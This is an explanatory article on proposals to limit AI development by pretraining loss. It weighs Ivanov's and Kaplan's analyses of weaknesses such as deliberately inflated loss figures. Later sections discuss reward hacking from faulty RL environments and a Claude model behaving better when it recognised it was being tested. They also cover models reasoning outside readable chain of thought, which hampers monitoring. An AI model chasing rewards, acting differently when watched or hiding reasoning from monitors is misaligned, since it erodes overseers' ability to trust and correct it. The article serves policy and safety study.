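Loss might be a better guide than compute to what a model can do. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight.

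Pretraining loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

Pachocki reports that an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss kept falling from the internal model's 0.732 at the rate METR measured, OpenAI would reach that range in February or March 2027, although this extrapolates a trend of less than a year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

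#### Gains that loss does not measure

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates only a model's minimum capability.

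Ivanov estimated how fast models would keep improving under such a limit. His 19 open models were all trained to reason, came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted their scores on the Epoch index to

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

with the loss corrected for differences between tokenizers. The constant c shows how much scores rise each year among models with equally good base models. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

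If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov calls that far from certain, and points out that halving the pace would be better than nothing and might even be the right amount. A limit might achieve less than he estimates, because companies would shift effort from pretraining to other methods. OpenAI's models have already improved quickly at almost the same loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 18 points in 11 months, or 20 points a year, compared with the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier. Much of that gain was probably a one-time benefit of teaching models to reason, but another such advance could come while a limit was in force.

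#### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also expects a limit to distort the measure. A company could stay within the limit by keeping its loss high, which is easy to do without weakening the final product. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other goals to the training objective, or test the model on text in a format it had not learned. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

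This can happen even if companies do not intend to cheat. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by having a worse figure. But a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results to lower its score on a capabilities index, which auditors could more easily discover. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could also catch some manipulation of the loss. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators.

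#### More reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. Faulty rewards in even one environment can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

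In support, he published the results of an automated audit for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The order fits Kaplan's view that a stronger base model generalises better from alignment training. But the comparison covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison also varies the base model, whereas the worry about a limit is about what happens when companies increase reinforcement learning.

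OpenAI has the opposite worry. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the steps they write before an answer, and OpenAI found that as a model's loss falls, it can do more tasks without writing any steps. A stronger base model could therefore do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that the models used as monitors also improve with better pretraining, and considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk. Neither company has published a measurement that compares the two risks.

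#### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what both companies fear, but it is the hardest to quantify. Pachocki's limits were also meant to draw on measurements besides loss, so the two proposals differ mainly in how much weight they give to loss.

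A common limit would also need a common scale, because OpenAI's 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 come from different private test sets. Mowshowitz thinks it is enough at first for each company to publish the trend within its own family of models. That would not be enough for a binding limit, but Ivanov's test would provide a common scale if the companies let an outsider run it on their base models.
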